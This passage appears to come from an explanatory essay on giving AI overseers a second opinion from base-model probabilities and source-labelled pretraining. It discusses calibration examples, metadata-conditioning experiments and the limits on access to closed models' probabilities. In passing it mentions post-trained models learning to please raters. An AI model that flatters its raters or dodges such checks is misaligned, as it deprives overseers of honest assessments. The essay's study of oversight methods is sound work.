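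Suppose half the products in some category are safe, and manufacturers call 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones safe. A perfect predictor of manufacturers' statements would give "safe" a probability of 77.5%, but a product that its manufacturer calls safe has only a 61% chance of being safe. If an independent laboratory calls 95% of safe products and 5% of unsafe ones safe, a product that the laboratory calls safe has a 95% chance of being safe. An overseer wants to know the chance that the product is safe, which is 61% or 95% depending on who called it safe, but an ordinary base model may give something closer to 77.5%.

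The proposal faces several objections:

- **The model may not learn what "true" means.** Outside maths and science, nearly all its training text would consist of claims. Bengio and colleagues would make the system always consider the truth of a claim as one explanation for why people made it. They expect truth to win out because one fact can explain what many sources wrote, but they present this as an assumption to test. A widely copied mistake might explain the same text equally well.
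- **Someone has to do the labelling.** Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this step but give no algorithm. If people rate the reliability of sources, their biases will enter the training data again.
- **Missing labels can mislead.** If most of the texts with a named author are academic papers, asking for any named author may produce academic prose.
- **Labels don't guarantee good extrapolation.** No training text dates from 2030, so a model asked for a news article from that year might still draw on science fiction.

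Experiments with source labels have had mixed results. The idea goes back at least to CTRL (2019), which *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) credits with introducing it. CTRL's developers put a code for the source in front of each training document, and users could steer the model by choosing a code. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes a model whose developers added the source and date to its training text to make it more trustworthy.

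In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on text labelled with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for educational quality made no noticeable difference, which is discouraging for reliability labels, although educational quality isn't the same as truthfulness. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments on artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading when the prompt was short. An overseer's question is often short, so such a model may depend on the overseer to supply the right labels.

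### Access to base-model probabilities

Anyone who downloads a base model's weights can compute the probability of every token in any text. Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Ai2's Olmo 3 all have downloadable base versions. But developers don't release base versions of their most advanced models, as Grief-Albert and colleagues noted. Anthropic's researchers could use the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, but an outside overseer would have to use a weaker model from another developer. That model may share fewer of the chat model's errors, but it has also learned less, so it may disagree with the chat model only because it lacks the relevant information.

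Public interfaces to closed models are a poor substitute for base models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 series returns probabilities for at most five tokens at each step, compared with twenty for the previous generation, and excluded these models as judges for that reason. Five tokens are usually enough for a question with four lettered options, but not for scoring a text that someone else wrote, because many of its tokens may fall outside the top five. The probabilities also come from the post-trained model, so they don't provide the second opinion an overseer wants.

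Even a downloadable base model may have learned from chat models. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and instructions for Qwen3's pretraining, and Ai2 included instruction data and written reasoning in a late stage of Olmo 3's pretraining. Web pages now also contain many chatbot transcripts. This needn't harm calibration, since pretraining on such text still minimizes log loss. But it weakens the argument that a base model has never learned to please raters, because some of its training text came from models that were trained to please them.

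It also makes the results of Zhang and colleagues harder to interpret, since Qwen3-4B-Base's pretraining data may include text about how AI judges score responses. They repeated the experiment with the base version of Llama 3 8B, which came out before HelpSteer2. Its agreement with GPT-5.4 on that benchmark was 0.50 before training, compared with 0.63 for the Qwen model. Exposure to such text could explain the gap, but so could many other differences between the two models.
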